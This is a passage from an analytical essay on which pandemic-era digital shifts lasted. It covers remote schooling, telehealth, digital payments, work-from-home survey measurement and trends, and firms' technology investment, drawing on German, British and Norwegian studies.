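Schools made the largest switch to remote teaching and reversed it most completely. UNESCO counted about 1.6 billion pupils and students affected by closures in the spring of 2020, roughly nine in ten worldwide. Far fewer learned online. Many countries taught by television or radio, and UNICEF estimated that year that at least 463 million children could not get remote lessons of any kind. As schools reopened, ordinary lessons returned to classrooms.

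Schools kept the devices they had acquired for online lessons. In a survey by the EdWeek Research Center, about two-thirds of American educators said their district had a device for every middle and high school pupil before the pandemic, and 90% said it did by March 2021. These figures show access to devices, but not how much of a lesson takes place on them. To maintain that access, schools have to replace laptops every few years, and the emergency money that bought many of them has run out.

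*Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Engzell, Frey and Verhagen, 2021) used unusually good data to estimate how much learning pupils lost while they were at home. Dutch primary schools test pupils in the middle and at the end of each school year. In 2020 the first test fell just before the lockdown and the second just after schools reopened, with eight weeks of closure in between. The study compared the progress of about 350,000 pupils between the two tests with progress over the same months in the three previous years.

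Pupils finished about three percentile points, or 0.08 standard deviations, lower than they would have in a normal year. This equals about a fifth of a school year's learning, roughly what pupils would normally learn in the eight weeks that schools were closed, so on average they learned little or nothing at home. The loss was up to 60% larger for children whose parents had little education.

The Netherlands had short closures and very good home internet, so this is closer to a best case than a typical one. The estimate includes the effects of everything else that happened to children that spring, such as a parent losing work, and cannot separate them from the effect of the quality of remote teaching. It also does not show how much pupils later caught up.

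### Why some changes lasted

Medicare's looser rules were necessary for telehealth to keep its gains, but they do not explain how much of it survived. The waivers have covered visits for both diabetes and depression since 2020. Yet Medical Economics' *Telehealth has become 'essential' for older Medicare patients* (2026) reports that nearly half of Medicare's outpatient mental-health visits took place by phone or video between 2021 and 2023, and that the share was lower for physical conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A therapist can do most of the job by talking, but a doctor sometimes needs to examine a patient's foot in person. Medicare once reserved telehealth largely for rural patients, but in 2024, with the limits lifted, 26% of urban patients used it, compared with 19% of rural patients, perhaps because rural internet connections are worse.

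Most of the effort of switching to digital payment comes at the start, when people open an account, learn the app and get over the habit of using cash. Klapper and colleagues found that this habit was the most common reason in every region for not paying merchants digitally. In *Breaking the Cash Habit*, CGAP, a group that promotes access to finance, reports that 80% of users of bKash, a mobile-money service in Bangladesh, at first said they preferred cash, but 90% wanted to keep paying merchants digitally once they had tried it. The 90% figure may be too high for people pushed into digital payment by a lockdown, since people who choose to try it are probably keener.

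Getting started with a digital service was not enough to make people keep using it. Online shoppers had learned how to order and schools had bought laptops, but both went back to their earlier habits. Digital payments lasted because they stayed cheap and convenient after the emergency. India's government set the fee that merchants pay on UPI to zero at the start of 2020. There is more reason to use cash in Nigeria, where 42% of businesses told researchers that failed payments were a key concern.

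Remote lessons had neither advantage. The Dutch pupils learned little from them even with good internet, and parents also needed someone to look after young children during the day.

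## Working from home

Office work moved into people's homes in the same weeks as school lessons, and much of it stayed there. Americans worked about 7% of their full paid days at home in 2019 and over 60% in May 2020. By July 2026 the share was about 26%, according to one of the most widely cited surveys. Other surveys give lower figures, and economists still disagree about which is right. But every survey with comparable figures from before and after 2020 shows a large, lasting rise, which makes remote work the clearest level shift of the pandemic.

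### Where the 26% comes from

The economists José María Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis have run the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA) online since May 2020. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. Each month the economists survey up to 10,000 US residents aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000 in an earlier year. Market-research firms recruit the respondents from panels of people who take surveys for cash, vouchers or points, and the invitation does not reveal the topic. The economists discard answers from people who finished too quickly to have read the questions, then weight the rest to match the workforce by age, sex, education and earnings.

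Respondents report, for each day of the previous week, whether they worked six hours or more and where, so an hour of email at home after dinner does not count as working from home. Someone who worked at home on Monday and Friday and commuted on the other three workdays is counted as working from home 40% of the time.

The survey question has changed twice. Until October 2020, respondents could only choose between home and business premises for the whole week. For the next year they reported a number of days, but Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2025) explain in *Methodological Note* that some people seemed to be clicking "5+" without reading. A day-by-day question replaced that version in November 2021, and the economists adjusted the older answers using six months in which they asked both questions. The original wording probably distorted the 2020 results little, because few people split their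 week then. The May 2020 peak is a share of people who were working at the time, so it leaves out the many cooks and shop assistants who weren't.

Since the survey did not exist in 2019, its baseline comes from the American Time Use Survey, in which government interviewers phone people and record what they did over 24 hours. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) calculates from these time diaries that Americans worked 7.2% of full workdays at home in 2019. An older set of diaries puts the share at 0.4% in 1965.

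### "Almost 40 years" of growth

Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, equate the rise in working from home since 2019 with almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace. This figure depends heavily on the method.

With the straight line used above for online shopping, the answer is far larger. The share of days at home rose by 6.8 percentage points in the 54 years to 2019, or 0.126 a year. The rise from 7.2% to 26% is 18.8 points, which would have taken about 150 years. The alternative is to assume that the share grew by a constant percentage of its own value:

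years of growth = ln(new share ÷ old share) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate, which is 5.5% if the share went from 0.4% to 7.2%. The result is then 24 years.

| Assumed growth, 1965 to 2019 | Expected share in 2026 | Years of growth from the 2019 share to 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 0.4% to 7.2% | 8.1% | about 150 |
| Constant percentage, 0.4% to 7.2% | 10.5% | 24 |
| Constant percentage, 0.4% to 4.7% | 6.5% | 37 |

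The last row comes closest to "almost 40". Its 2019 figure of 4.7% is from a Census Bureau commuting survey that the economists used as their baseline in an earlier version of the series, according to *Working from Home Has Increased More Modestly Than Many Believe* (2023), from the Washington think tank AEI.

Working from home had been growing so slowly before the pandemic that percentage points are a more informative measure of the change than years of growth. On these figures, the share in 2026 is 15 to 20 points higher than it would have been without the pandemic. The choice of trend affects the conclusion for online shopping but not for working from home, because every expected share in the table is far below 26%.

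### Stable, or slowly falling

Barrero and colleagues say remote work has stabilised since about 2023, but their yearly figures support this more clearly for some workers than for others.

| Share of full paid days at home | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 31.4% | 20.3% | 20.1% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| One to three years of college | 39.0% | 27.6% | 25.9% | 25.1% | 23.9% | 23.1% |
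| Four-year degree | 54.5% | 37.2% | 34.8% | 33.8% | 33.2% | 30.8% |
| Graduate degree | 59.0% | 39.5% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 34.5% | 32.7% |

Among people with graduate degrees, the share fell from 36.0% in 2024 to 32.7% in 2026, a drop of about a tenth. Among people with four-year degrees, it has fallen slightly more since 2023. "Stable" is therefore too strong a word for these two groups, which do the most remote work.

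One month's figure is not enough to establish a trend. *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) reports an overall work-from-home share of 27.3% in December 2025, 24.5% in January 2026 and 26.9% in March. But the yearly averages rest on tens of thousands of answers, so a fall of three or four points in them is probably not due to chance. The decline is also slow. At its recent pace, the share among people with graduate degrees would take about 15 years to reach the 7% that the whole workforce averaged in 2019.

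The mix of arrangements has shifted slightly in the same direction. In the year to August 2026, 62% of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 12% were fully remote and 26% were hybrid, splitting the week between home and workplace. In the first half of 2023, the shares were 59%, 12% and 29%. The fully remote share is unchanged, while some hybrid workers seem to have returned to working on site every day.

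The time diaries show little change from 2023 through 2025. According to government figures compiled by Roam, which makes virtual-office software, the share of full-time workers who did any work at home on an average workday was 23.8% in 2019, 39.6% in 2021, 35.0% in 2023, 33.4% in 2024 and 34.9% in 2025. Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026) reports that the share among all workers rose from 24% in 2019 to 34% in 2022 and has changed little since.

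Several large employers have ordered their staff back to the office, but Maurer (2026), in *Remote Work Holds Steady, New BLS Data Shows*, points out that national rates of remote work have hardly changed. This is partly because staff don't fully comply. Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *Remote Work from the Office*, found that they come in about one day a week less than their employer requires. Most employers also don't seem to be planning a full return. SWAA respondents report that their employers plan for them to work from home 1.3 to 1.5 days a week over the next year, close to what they do now. Tello-Trillo (2025) reports that when the Census Bureau asked more than 150,000 firms a similar question in the winter of 2024–25, they expected the average to still be one day a week in five years.

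### How much remote work there really is

The SWAA's level is harder to defend than its trend. Buckman and colleagues compared it with government surveys, limiting each as far as possible to people aged 20 to 64 who earned more than a small minimum and had worked in the relevant week or day. For 2023, they got these results:

| Survey | Method | Share of work done at home |
|---|---|---|
| Household Pulse Survey | Online, Census Bureau | 29.1% of days |
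| SWAA | Online, paid panels | 28.7% of days |
| American Time Use Survey | Phone, 24-hour diary | 19.8% of days |
| Current Population Survey | Phone and in person | 14.3% of hours |

The highest figure comes from a question about whether anyone in the household worked at home. It drops to 24.9% when the economists use people's answers about themselves instead.

The lowest figure is probably too low. It comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. In 2023 its interviewers introduced the topic by mentioning the pandemic, which may have led people to leave out remote work no longer related to COVID. The results are also hard to reconcile with the time diaries, whose participants come from the same pool. In the diaries, 32.6% of workers did some work at home on a single day, while only 19.5% in the CPS reported doing any in a whole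 week. The CPS question refers to working at home "for pay", which people may not take to include answering email at night.

In October 2023, Buckman and colleagues tested how the wording of the CPS questions affected estimates of working from home. They gave the CPS questions to a quarter of that month's SWAA respondents and a revised version to another quarter. The revised version dropped the reference to the pandemic, replaced "for pay" with "for your job" and counted coffee shops as home. The new wording raised the estimated share of hours worked from home from 23% to 26%.

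They conclude from this that the CPS understates remote work. But the same test also casts doubt on the SWAA. The original CPS questions produced 23% among SWAA respondents and about 14% in the CPS itself. Since the wording was identical, most of the nine-point gap must come from who answers each survey and how. Some of it arises because the SWAA includes self-employed people, whom the economists removed from the CPS figure. The CPS has since dropped the reference to the pandemic, and its figure has barely moved. In March 2026 it was 15.5% of hours for all workers aged 16 and over, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked* (2026).

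#### The case for 20%

The economics writer Nicholas Decker argues in *How Many People Work From Home?* (2026) that the time diaries are right. His main point is that people who fill in online surveys for money probably also do more of their work online than others of the same age, education and income. Weighting cannot remove this difference.

As evidence, Decker cites a figure from the appendix to Buckman and colleagues' paper. Among SWAA respondents whose in-person workplace was a restaurant, hotel or similar business, the average share of days at home was 20.2% in mid-2022. That is very hard to believe, even though some of these people may be managers or caterers who do their accounts at home. In the Census Bureau's survey of firms, the average in that sector was 0.1 days a week, or about 2%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *52.5 percent of workers in financial activities teleworked in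 June 2026* (2026) gives 3.9% as the share of hotel and restaurant workers who did any telework.

A comparison by education also supports Decker. For people with degrees, the SWAA's 2026 figures are six or seven percentage points higher than the CPS's. For people with only a high school education, the CPS figure is 6.7%, while the SWAA figure for everyone without college is 19.1%. The surveys therefore differ most on the people who do the least remote work. Barrero and colleagues warn that their sample may contain too many technically skilled people, especially among the least educated.

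Decker's other argument is weaker. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. Decker reviewed the occupations again with the help of an AI model, cut the estimate to 25%, mostly by removing teachers, and concluded that the share of remote work could not be higher than that. But the SWAA measures days worked from home, including those from jobs that are only partly remote. For example, a professor who teaches on three days and marks essays at home on the other two works from home for 40% of the week. The 25% ceiling may also be too low, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* gives a much higher figure for 2024–25.

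Surveys of employers help explain why the estimates differ. In November 2024, senior managers' answers to an Atlanta Fed survey implied that their full-time staff worked 20% of days at home. The figure was 22% for comparable SWAA respondents, meaning full-time employees at firms at least five years old. The Census Bureau's survey of firms found one day a week, which is also about 20%. Much of the gap between 20% and 26% therefore comes from people whom the employer surveys leave out, such as the self-employed, who were about four times as likely as employees to be fully remote in 2023.

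For employees, then, 20% is a good estimate. The figure for all workers is probably a few points higher, which makes the SWAA's 26% somewhat too high and the CPS figure clearly too low.

#### The jump on each measure

If the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA) overestimates working from home, comparing its figures with a pre-pandemic baseline from time diaries exaggerates the rise. AEI made this criticism in 2023, and it was fair. AEI avoided the problem by using the same survey before and after the pandemic began.

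| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA joined to time diaries, full days at home | 7.2% (2019) | about 26% (July 2026) |
| Time diaries only, full days at home | 6.7% (2019) | 21.7% (2022) |
| American Community Survey, workers mainly at home | 5.1% (2019) | 13.9% (2023) |
| Time diaries, full-time workers who did any work at home that day | 23.8% (2019) | 34.9% (2025) |

The share of full days roughly tripled in the time diaries, compared with a rise of more than three and a half times in the joined series. The American Community Survey, a very large Census Bureau survey, captures mostly fully remote workers because it offers "worked from home" as one way of getting to work and steers hybrid workers towards naming their car or train. That share also more than doubled, and it has since slipped only slightly. Fox (2025), in *The Great Shift to Remote Work Has Hit a New Normal*,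 reports 13.8% for all workers in 2023 and 13.3% in 2024. The last row rises least because many people already did a little work at home in 2019. (The CPS did not ask a comparable question before the pandemic.)

Office attendance data provide a check on surveys about remote work. Kastle, a security company, counts the people who swipe into 2,600 American buildings. Attendance has stayed at around half its February 2020 level since late 2022, and in 2024 it was 32% on Fridays. Phone-location data from another company, Placer.ai, show a smaller drop of 28% in October 2024. Some of the missing visitors may have lost their jobs or moved to other buildings, but the drop is largest on Fridays, which suggests hybrid work.

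### Other countries

Remote work has lasted outside the United States too, although evidence from before 2020 is thinner. *The Global Persistence of Work from Home* (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 16,422 full-time workers with degrees in 40 countries, conducted between November 2024 and February 2025. In the 22 countries surveyed three times, the average fell from 1.6 days a week at home in 2022 to 1.33 in 2023, then only slightly, to 1.27, in the latest round.

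Remote work varies widely between countries. *Working from Home in 2025*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that graduates work from home 1.5 to 2 days a week in English-speaking countries, 1 to 1.5 in Europe, about one in Latin America and Africa, and half a day to one day in Asia. Culture seems to be part of the explanation. *Why Working from Home Varies across Countries and People*, by Zarate, Barrero and colleagues, found that how individualistic a country's culture is accounts for 29% of the variation. An earlier round of the survey also found more remote work in places where lockdowns had been longer and stricter, which is consistent with the forced trial having a lasting effect.

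Like the SWAA, these surveys recruit respondents online and probably share its upward bias. They also cover only graduates, so in a country where few people have a degree, an average of one remote day a week among graduates may amount to very little remote work overall.

### Why so much of it lasted

Most of the technology for remote work was ready before the pandemic. In 2000, Zoom, Dropbox and Slack did not exist and almost nobody had broadband at home, but by 2018 more than 70% of American adults had it. The World Economic Forum's *Work from home* (2021), by three economists, argued on these grounds that the change had been brewing for 30 years and that the pandemic merely sped it up. It also accurately forecast that a hybrid model would follow. But "sped up" understates the change, since remote work would have needed decades to get this far at its old pace.

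Firms had not switched to remote work before the pandemic, even though the tools existed and people liked using them. Barrero and colleagues (2023) attribute the later shift to the forced experiment of 2020. It gave firms information that a company trying remote work alone in 2018 could not have got, because its clients and suppliers were all still in the office. Most American workers surveyed said they had been more productive at home than they expected, and employers planned more remote days for workers whose productivity had exceeded expectations by more. Workers may have overrated their own productivity, but employers acted on similar impressions.

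By the time offices reopened, switching back no longer saved much money. Households had set up desks, companies had paid for laptops and software, and managers had learned to run a team over video. Remote work had also lost much of its stigma. Asking to work at home on Fridays could make an employee look lazy in 2019, but by 2022 many of their colleagues were doing it.

Americans value the option of working from home two or three days a week at about 8% of their pay, and workers across 27 countries value it at about 5%, according to research that Buckman and colleagues review. Most of these workers still want more time at home than they get. Among Americans who have worked at home since 2020, the gap is around half a day a week. Working from home also provides a larger benefit than online shopping, because hybrid workers avoid commuting every week, while online shopping saves an occasional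 trip.

A comparison of car makers shows that none of this made the outcome inevitable. In 2022, 45% of Honda's American job advertisements for engineers offered some remote work, compared with 23% at General Motors, 8% at Ford and zero at Tesla. In 2019, the share was near zero at all four. These companies recruit for similar jobs and can buy the same software, so much of the difference must come from their managers' choices.

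#### Patents for remote-work tools

Lasting demand for remote work should also encourage inventors to improve the technology for it, which would increase that demand further. Bloom, Davis and Zhestkova (2021), in *COVID-19 Shifted Patent Applications toward Technologies*, searched US patent applications for terms such as "video conferencing" and "telecommuting". The share of applications containing at least one of these terms more than doubled between January and September 2020. Chicago Booth, Davis's business school at the time, reports shares of 0.53% in January, 0.74% in February and 1.07% in July.

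The early part of that rise may have come from companies hurrying to patent inventions they had nearly finished, since a few weeks is too short to conceive, develop and file a new one. If so, the share should have fallen back once the backlog was gone.

Davis, Bloom and Codreanu (2026) checked this in *Demand-Driven Technical Change*, using 5.6 million applications filed between 2010 and mid-2025. With a slightly longer list of 49 terms, they found that the share rose from 0.42% in 2019 to 0.72% in 2023 and was still about 50% above its pre-pandemic level in mid-2025. Companies, mostly American ones, account for nearly all of the increase, and universities for almost none. Firms seem to have changed what they invent, and the change has outlasted any backlog.

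Davis and colleagues found a similar rise in the keyword count when they searched only patent titles, where a passing mention is unlikely. The effect is therefore real, and not just a result of lawyers starting to mention video calls in patents about something else. It is small in absolute terms, since more than 99% of applications still have nothing to do with remote work.

### What remote work does to productivity

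The best evidence on hybrid work comes from a randomised trial that Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang published in 2024. The participants were 1,612 engineers and marketing and finance staff at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company that Liang co-founded. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in all five days. Bloom (2025) reports that hybrid work had no effect on performance and reduced the quit rate by 35%. Replacing a trained engineer is expensive, so a company could profit from hybrid work even if it made nobody more productive.

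Full-time remote work can lower productivity. David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Sumit Shinde (2023) hired data-entry workers in India and randomly assigned them to work at home or in an office. Those at home were 18% less productive, partly because the office workers improved faster with practice. An earlier trial by Bloom, Liang and others found that call-centre staff at a Chinese company performed better when they worked at home four days a week.

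The trials differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. The Indian workers were new and had no office days, whereas the staff in the hybrid trial already knew their jobs and colleagues and still came in three days a week. New staff plausibly lose the most from working at home. Decker also cites research by Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais in which junior employees learned much less from senior ones when even small obstacles separated them. Decker notes that researchers tend to run trials where output is easy to count, so the results reveal little about, for example, a team designing a new product.

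In the Census Bureau's survey, firms most commonly reported that people are about equally productive at home and on site.

#### Remote work inside the office

Comparisons of home and office work also depend on what people do at the office. In September 2026, Emanuel and Harrington surveyed 1,835 full-time American workers with degrees about their most recent day there. They found that on roughly half of office days, people spend the whole day on video calls or working alone.

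The main cause is that teams no longer work in one place. About 71% of respondents had at least one teammate who was not in the office that day, and one absent colleague can move a whole meeting online. Emanuel and Harrington studied the records of one very large company, where four in ten employees belonged to a team based entirely in one office, down from eight in ten before the pandemic. A stricter attendance rule cannot fix this for an employee whose nearest teammate works in another city.

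This survey has no earlier round to compare with, but the government's time diaries show that Americans now spend more of their office days physically alone than they did before 2020. People meet online out of habit as well as because of distance. In the survey, 37% of respondents had attended at least one online meeting that day even though everyone in it was in the same office.

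## Firms' investment in digital technology

In March 2020, many firms had to buy laptops, video-call software and secure access to their files within days so that staff could work from home. It is less clear whether they also spent more on technology they did not need for the emergency, such as software that coordinates factory machines. Executives at the time thought their companies had advanced by years in almost everything. Later research on German firms found that the most advanced equipment spread at only about a third of its normal pace during the pandemic, and that much of what firms bought was for remote work.

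### What executives reported in 2020

The best-known figures come from *How COVID-19 has pushed companies over the technology tipping point*, a survey of executives by the consulting firm McKinsey in the summer of 2020. It estimated that companies had moved three to four years ahead in digitising their internal operations and their dealings with customers and suppliers, and seven years ahead in the share of their products that were digital or had digital features.

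The customer figure is based on executives' estimates of the share of their customer interactions that were digital. The average estimate was 20% in both June 2017 and May 2018, 36% in December 2019 and 58% in July 2020. Between June 2017 and December 2019 the share grew by 6.4 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would have reached almost 40% by July 2020. The reported share was 18 points higher, equal to about three years of growth. But all the growth up to December 2019 came after May 2018. Measured from then, the share grew by about ten points a year, which puts the July 2020 figure just over a year and a half ahead of that trend.

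A share like this can also rise without any new technology. Suppose a bank's customers contact it online 36 times an hour and visit its branches 64 times. If a lockdown cuts the visits to 26 and nothing else changes, the digital share rises from 36% to 58%, the same jump as in the survey. The seven-year lead for products has a similar weakness. A gym that closes its doors and sells only the online classes it already had becomes fully digital without developing anything new. McKinsey itself thought that companies had probably refocused what they offered, since a few months is too short to develop many new products.

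The executives also reported that expanding remote work had taken 11 days on average, and estimated that it would have taken 454 days before the crisis. For advanced technology in operations, the figures were 27 and 672 days. McKinsey asked about the speed of a change only if executives had seen that change, so the averages exclude companies that did not make it. The long pre-crisis estimates reflect priorities as well as technical difficulty, because just over half of the executives said these changes had not been a top priority before the crisis.

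Executives could tell that customers had moved online and that their own companies had reacted quickly. Most expected the changes to be permanent, though they could not know how much would last. They also answered the survey just after the online share of American retail sales had peaked.

### The German survey

For *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* (2025), Arntz, Böhm and colleagues surveyed managers at 3,003 German establishments (individual plants, shops or offices) by phone between October 2021 and July 2022, asking what technology they had bought, when and why. They drew the sample at random within each industry, size class and state, then weighted it to represent the whole country. They call the establishments firms, which is roughly accurate because three-quarters have fewer than ten employees.

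The study tested two hypotheses. One, the "crisis push", was that the pandemic sped up the adoption of frontier technology. There was some reason to expect this, because firms' spending on research and development tends to hold up in recessions, and government support had made credit easier to get than in the 2008 crisis. If the hypothesis was right, many firms would name the pandemic as the reason for their main investment, those investments would noticeably modernise their equipment, and the firms would plan to invest more afterwards.

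The "crisis shift" hypothesis is that the pandemic changed which technologies firms bought. If so, remote-work tools should make up a larger share of purchases, but most of these purchases should be minor and do little to modernise the firm as a whole. Both hypotheses could be true at once.

Interviewers described three levels of equipment to each manager. Manual equipment includes fax machines and drills, and digital equipment includes personal computers and ordinary industrial robots. Frontier technology largely runs itself and is fully integrated into the firm's central IT system. Examples are chatbots, smart robots and software that coordinates machines in real time. Cloud computing, a more familiar technology, also counts as frontier.

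Managers estimated how their equipment was divided between the three levels at the time of the survey and five years earlier, and how it would be divided five years later. Before the pandemic, frontier technology averaged only 4% of office equipment. Managers also named their most important frontier investment since 2016 and said whether they had made it before or during the pandemic and, if during, whether the pandemic was the reason. Arntz and colleagues added follow-up questions about secondary investments to catch as many pandemic-driven purchases as possible, which should have made an effect of the pandemic easier to detect.

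#### Fewer large investments

Before the pandemic, 22.3% of firms made their main frontier investment in office technology over an average of 3.54 years, or 6.3% a year. During the pandemic, 7.6% did so over an average of 2.11 years, or 3.6% a year. For production technology, which the interviewers discussed only with manufacturers, the annual rate fell from about 3% to 0.5%.

Only 3.7% of firms made their main office investment because of the pandemic. Including secondary investments, 10.1% bought some frontier office technology for that reason. Hardly any manufacturers bought production technology because of the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with the 27 days in McKinsey's survey.

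The fall in investment rates applies to each firm's most important purchase. When smaller purchases are included, about 26% of firms bought frontier office technology in the three and a half years before the pandemic and 16% in the two years after it began, or 7% to 8% a year in both periods. German firms therefore kept buying new office technology about as often as before, but their purchases during the pandemic changed their equipment much less.

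#### How 1.4 years were lost

To measure how much less, Arntz and colleagues compared firms that had made each kind of investment with similar firms that had not, allowing for industry, size, region, workforce and earlier technology. A pre-pandemic investment went with a rise of 12.5 percentage points in the frontier share of office equipment. An investment made because of the pandemic went with a rise of 5.0 points, and one made during it for other reasons with 1.7. Multiplying each by the share of firms that made such an investment gives its contribution to the average firm:

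before the pandemic: 25.6% × 12.5 = 3.20 points

because of the pandemic: 10.1% × 5.0 = 0.51 points

during it, for other reasons: 7.5% × 1.7 = 0.13 points

The counterfactual assumes that investment continued at its pre-pandemic pace. Investment had added 3.20 points in 3.54 years, or 0.904 a year, so it should have added 1.91 points in the 2.11 pandemic years. It actually added 0.64. The gap, calculated from unrounded figures, is 1.28 points, which at 0.904 a year equals a loss of 1.4 years of normal investment. Firms therefore missed two-thirds of the modernisation expected in those two years.

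From 2016 to 2022, the frontier share of office equipment rose by 3.0 points. Without the loss, it would have risen by about 4.3 points, or 43% more. Arntz and colleagues round this up to 50%.

A second counterfactual used firms' plans from before COVID. In the survey's 2016 round, 465 of the firms had said how much frontier technology they expected to have five years later.

| Rise in the frontier share of office equipment, in percentage points | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic | Missing |
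|---|---|---|---|
| What investment added | 3.20 | 0.64 | |
| Counterfactual from the pre-pandemic pace | 3.20 | 1.91 | 1.28 |
| Counterfactual from firms' 2016 plans | 3.53 | 2.11 | 1.48 |

Firms often plan more than they carry out, but before the pandemic these plans were close to what happened, so they are a reasonable baseline. Using them as the baseline gives a slightly higher estimate of the loss.

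#### How far to trust the estimate

The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the 12.5 and 5.0 points both have wide margins of error. Even if the true figures were 9.5 and 8.5, about as favourable to the pandemic as the 95% margins allow, firms would still have lost about eight months. The 5.0 is also probably too high, because the firms that invested in response to the pandemic had already reported more ambitious plans in 2016.

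But the survey may also understate the eventual effect of pandemic-era purchases, because a system that a firm bought late in 2021 had little time to replace older equipment before the spring of 2022.

Memory is a bigger problem. Among firms with complete answers in both rounds, managers in 2022 recalled that the frontier share had risen by 2.4 points since 2016, but compared with the same firms' 2016 answers, it had fallen by 2.4 points. Equipment rarely becomes less advanced, so managers had probably raised their standard for frontier technology. This makes the 3-point total doubtful. The 1.4-year figure is less affected because it compares investors with non-investors, and pre-pandemic investors are well ahead on either measure.

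The survey also cannot show directly that the pandemic caused the slowdown. Firms that had suffered more from closures, local infections or falling demand did not invest less than others. Arntz and colleagues infer that the pandemic worked mainly through uncertainty and weak demand across the whole economy. That is plausible and fits the theory that uncertain firms postpone investments they cannot reverse, but it means that the estimate depends on timing. The 1.4 years therefore include the effect of anything else that held back German firms after February 2020, including the supply shortages of 2021 and, for the later interviews, the war in Ukraine.

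The survey also covers only one country, and it ended in July 2022, too early to show whether firms caught up later. Firms' plans gave little sign that they would. Those that had invested before the pandemic expected to add far more frontier technology over the next five years than those that had not. Investing because of the pandemic was generally not associated with plans to add more, except among the 3.7% whose main investment was because of the pandemic.

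### What firms bought instead

There is strong evidence from Germany that firms shifted their office investments toward remote-work infrastructure and communication tools during the pandemic. Arntz and colleagues classified 2,526 office investments by purpose, using a neural network trained on hand-sorted examples. Remote-work infrastructure and communication tools made up little more than 10% of these investments before the pandemic. During the pandemic, they made up over 20% of the investments that firms made for other reasons and more than half of those made because of it.

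Other kinds of technology made up a smaller share of pandemic-driven investments than of earlier ones. Data analysis and software for management, planning and product design had together accounted for over 15% of investments before the pandemic, but they almost disappeared from the pandemic-driven ones. The shares for cloud computing and online selling also fell slightly, even though lockdowns might seem the ideal time to buy both. The economists found the same shift when they looked only at firms that made pandemic-driven investments, so it does not just reflect a change in which firms were investing.

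Firms redirected their investment while the total fell. This redirection helped them get through the crisis. In firms that invested because of the pandemic, the share of employees working from home rose by about 21 percentage points more than in similar firms that had not. These firms also seem to have relied less on short-time work, Germany's job-retention scheme, but that difference is not statistically significant after accounting for how hard the pandemic hit each firm.

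A small group of firms, those that invested during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to it, behaved as the optimistic theory of recessions predicts. The share of their staff on short-time work was 11 to 17 percentage points higher, and some of them may have used the quiet months to install equipment.

### Studies that found a push

Many researchers came to a more positive conclusion. The OECD wrote during the crisis that firms, workers and consumers had adopted digital technologies "much faster and to a much larger extent" than they otherwise would have.

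*The Pandemic Push* (Gathmann, Kagerl and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2021 survey of 1,941 private German establishments. Two in three had invested in digital technology or planned to, and about half of all firms gave the pandemic as the reason, roughly five times the 10.1% in the other German survey. Most of the difference must come from what each survey counted. Gathmann and colleagues included laptops, cameras, Microsoft Teams and faster internet, whereas Arntz and colleagues would class a laptop as ordinary digital equipment.

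Estimates of how many British firms adopted new digital technology during the pandemic depend heavily on which firms were surveyed. The Centre for Economic Performance (CEP), at the London School of Economics, ran two surveys with the Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby. Economics Observatory's *Firms' digital innovation in the pandemic* reports that over 60% of firms had adopted new digital technology by July 2020 and 75% by July 2021. But only 425 firms took part in the second survey, and they were larger than the typical British firm. When the national statistics office asked a larger and more representative sample a similar question in August 2021, 28% said they had adopted new technology and 46% were not sure. If the rest said no, just over half of the firms that gave a definite answer had adopted new technology, so the true figure could be well above 28% and still well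 below 75%.

The CEP researchers compared their results with the 13% of British firms that had significantly changed how they produced goods or services in the three years to 2018. That is a stricter standard than buying a video-call subscription, so the comparison exaggerates the increase. Most firms also told Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha that the pandemic had brought forward plans they already had. Only 11% to 34%, depending on the type of innovation, said it had prompted them to innovate. A firm that replaces its website in 2020 instead of 2022 adds to the count for 2020, but by 2022 it is no further ahead than it would have been.

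*Digital adoption during COVID-19* (Calvino, Criscuolo and Ughi, 2024) uses a commercial database of the digital products that firms in 20 European countries had installed. According to an OECD overview, *Diagnosis and policy action for sustainable and inclusive productivity growth*, about 80% of the firms introduced a new IT system in 2020 or 2021, 50% introduced a product for digital sales and 45% one for the digital workplace. These records are better evidence than opinions or recollections. But firms replace IT systems all the time, so the 80% figure cannot show that adoption sped up unless it is compared with the equivalent figure for an earlier period, such as 2018 and 2019.

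The World Bank surveys that Avalos and colleagues used cover the most firms, more than 65,000. The IFC, the World Bank's arm for private business, reports that by the last round, in 2021, 45% of firms had started or increased their use of digital technology in response to the pandemic, but only 28% had invested in it. Firms mostly used it to reach customers. Among those that had turned to digital tools, 64% used them for marketing and 55% for sales, but only 26% for planning production.

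#### Norway, where firms did both

The strongest evidence that firms did more than buy laptops comes from Norway. *Creative Disruption* (Barth, Bryson and Dale-Olsen, 2022) analyses a November 2020 survey answered by nearly 7,000 private firms with more than ten employees. Because of the pandemic, 41% had adopted new technology, and 85% of this adoption involved digital tools beyond Zoom, Teams and similar software. The questionnaire's examples of modern technology included advanced robots, process-control systems and cloud-based operations. Most of the changes were permanent, and most were not simply existing plans brought forward.

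But 39% of firms had also postponed scheduled investments in technology, and some firms did both. Barth and colleagues conclude that the pandemic "massively disrupted" firms' plans, which describes the result better than calling it a push or a slowdown. The percentages do not measure how much money or equipment was involved in either case, so total investment could have risen or fallen.

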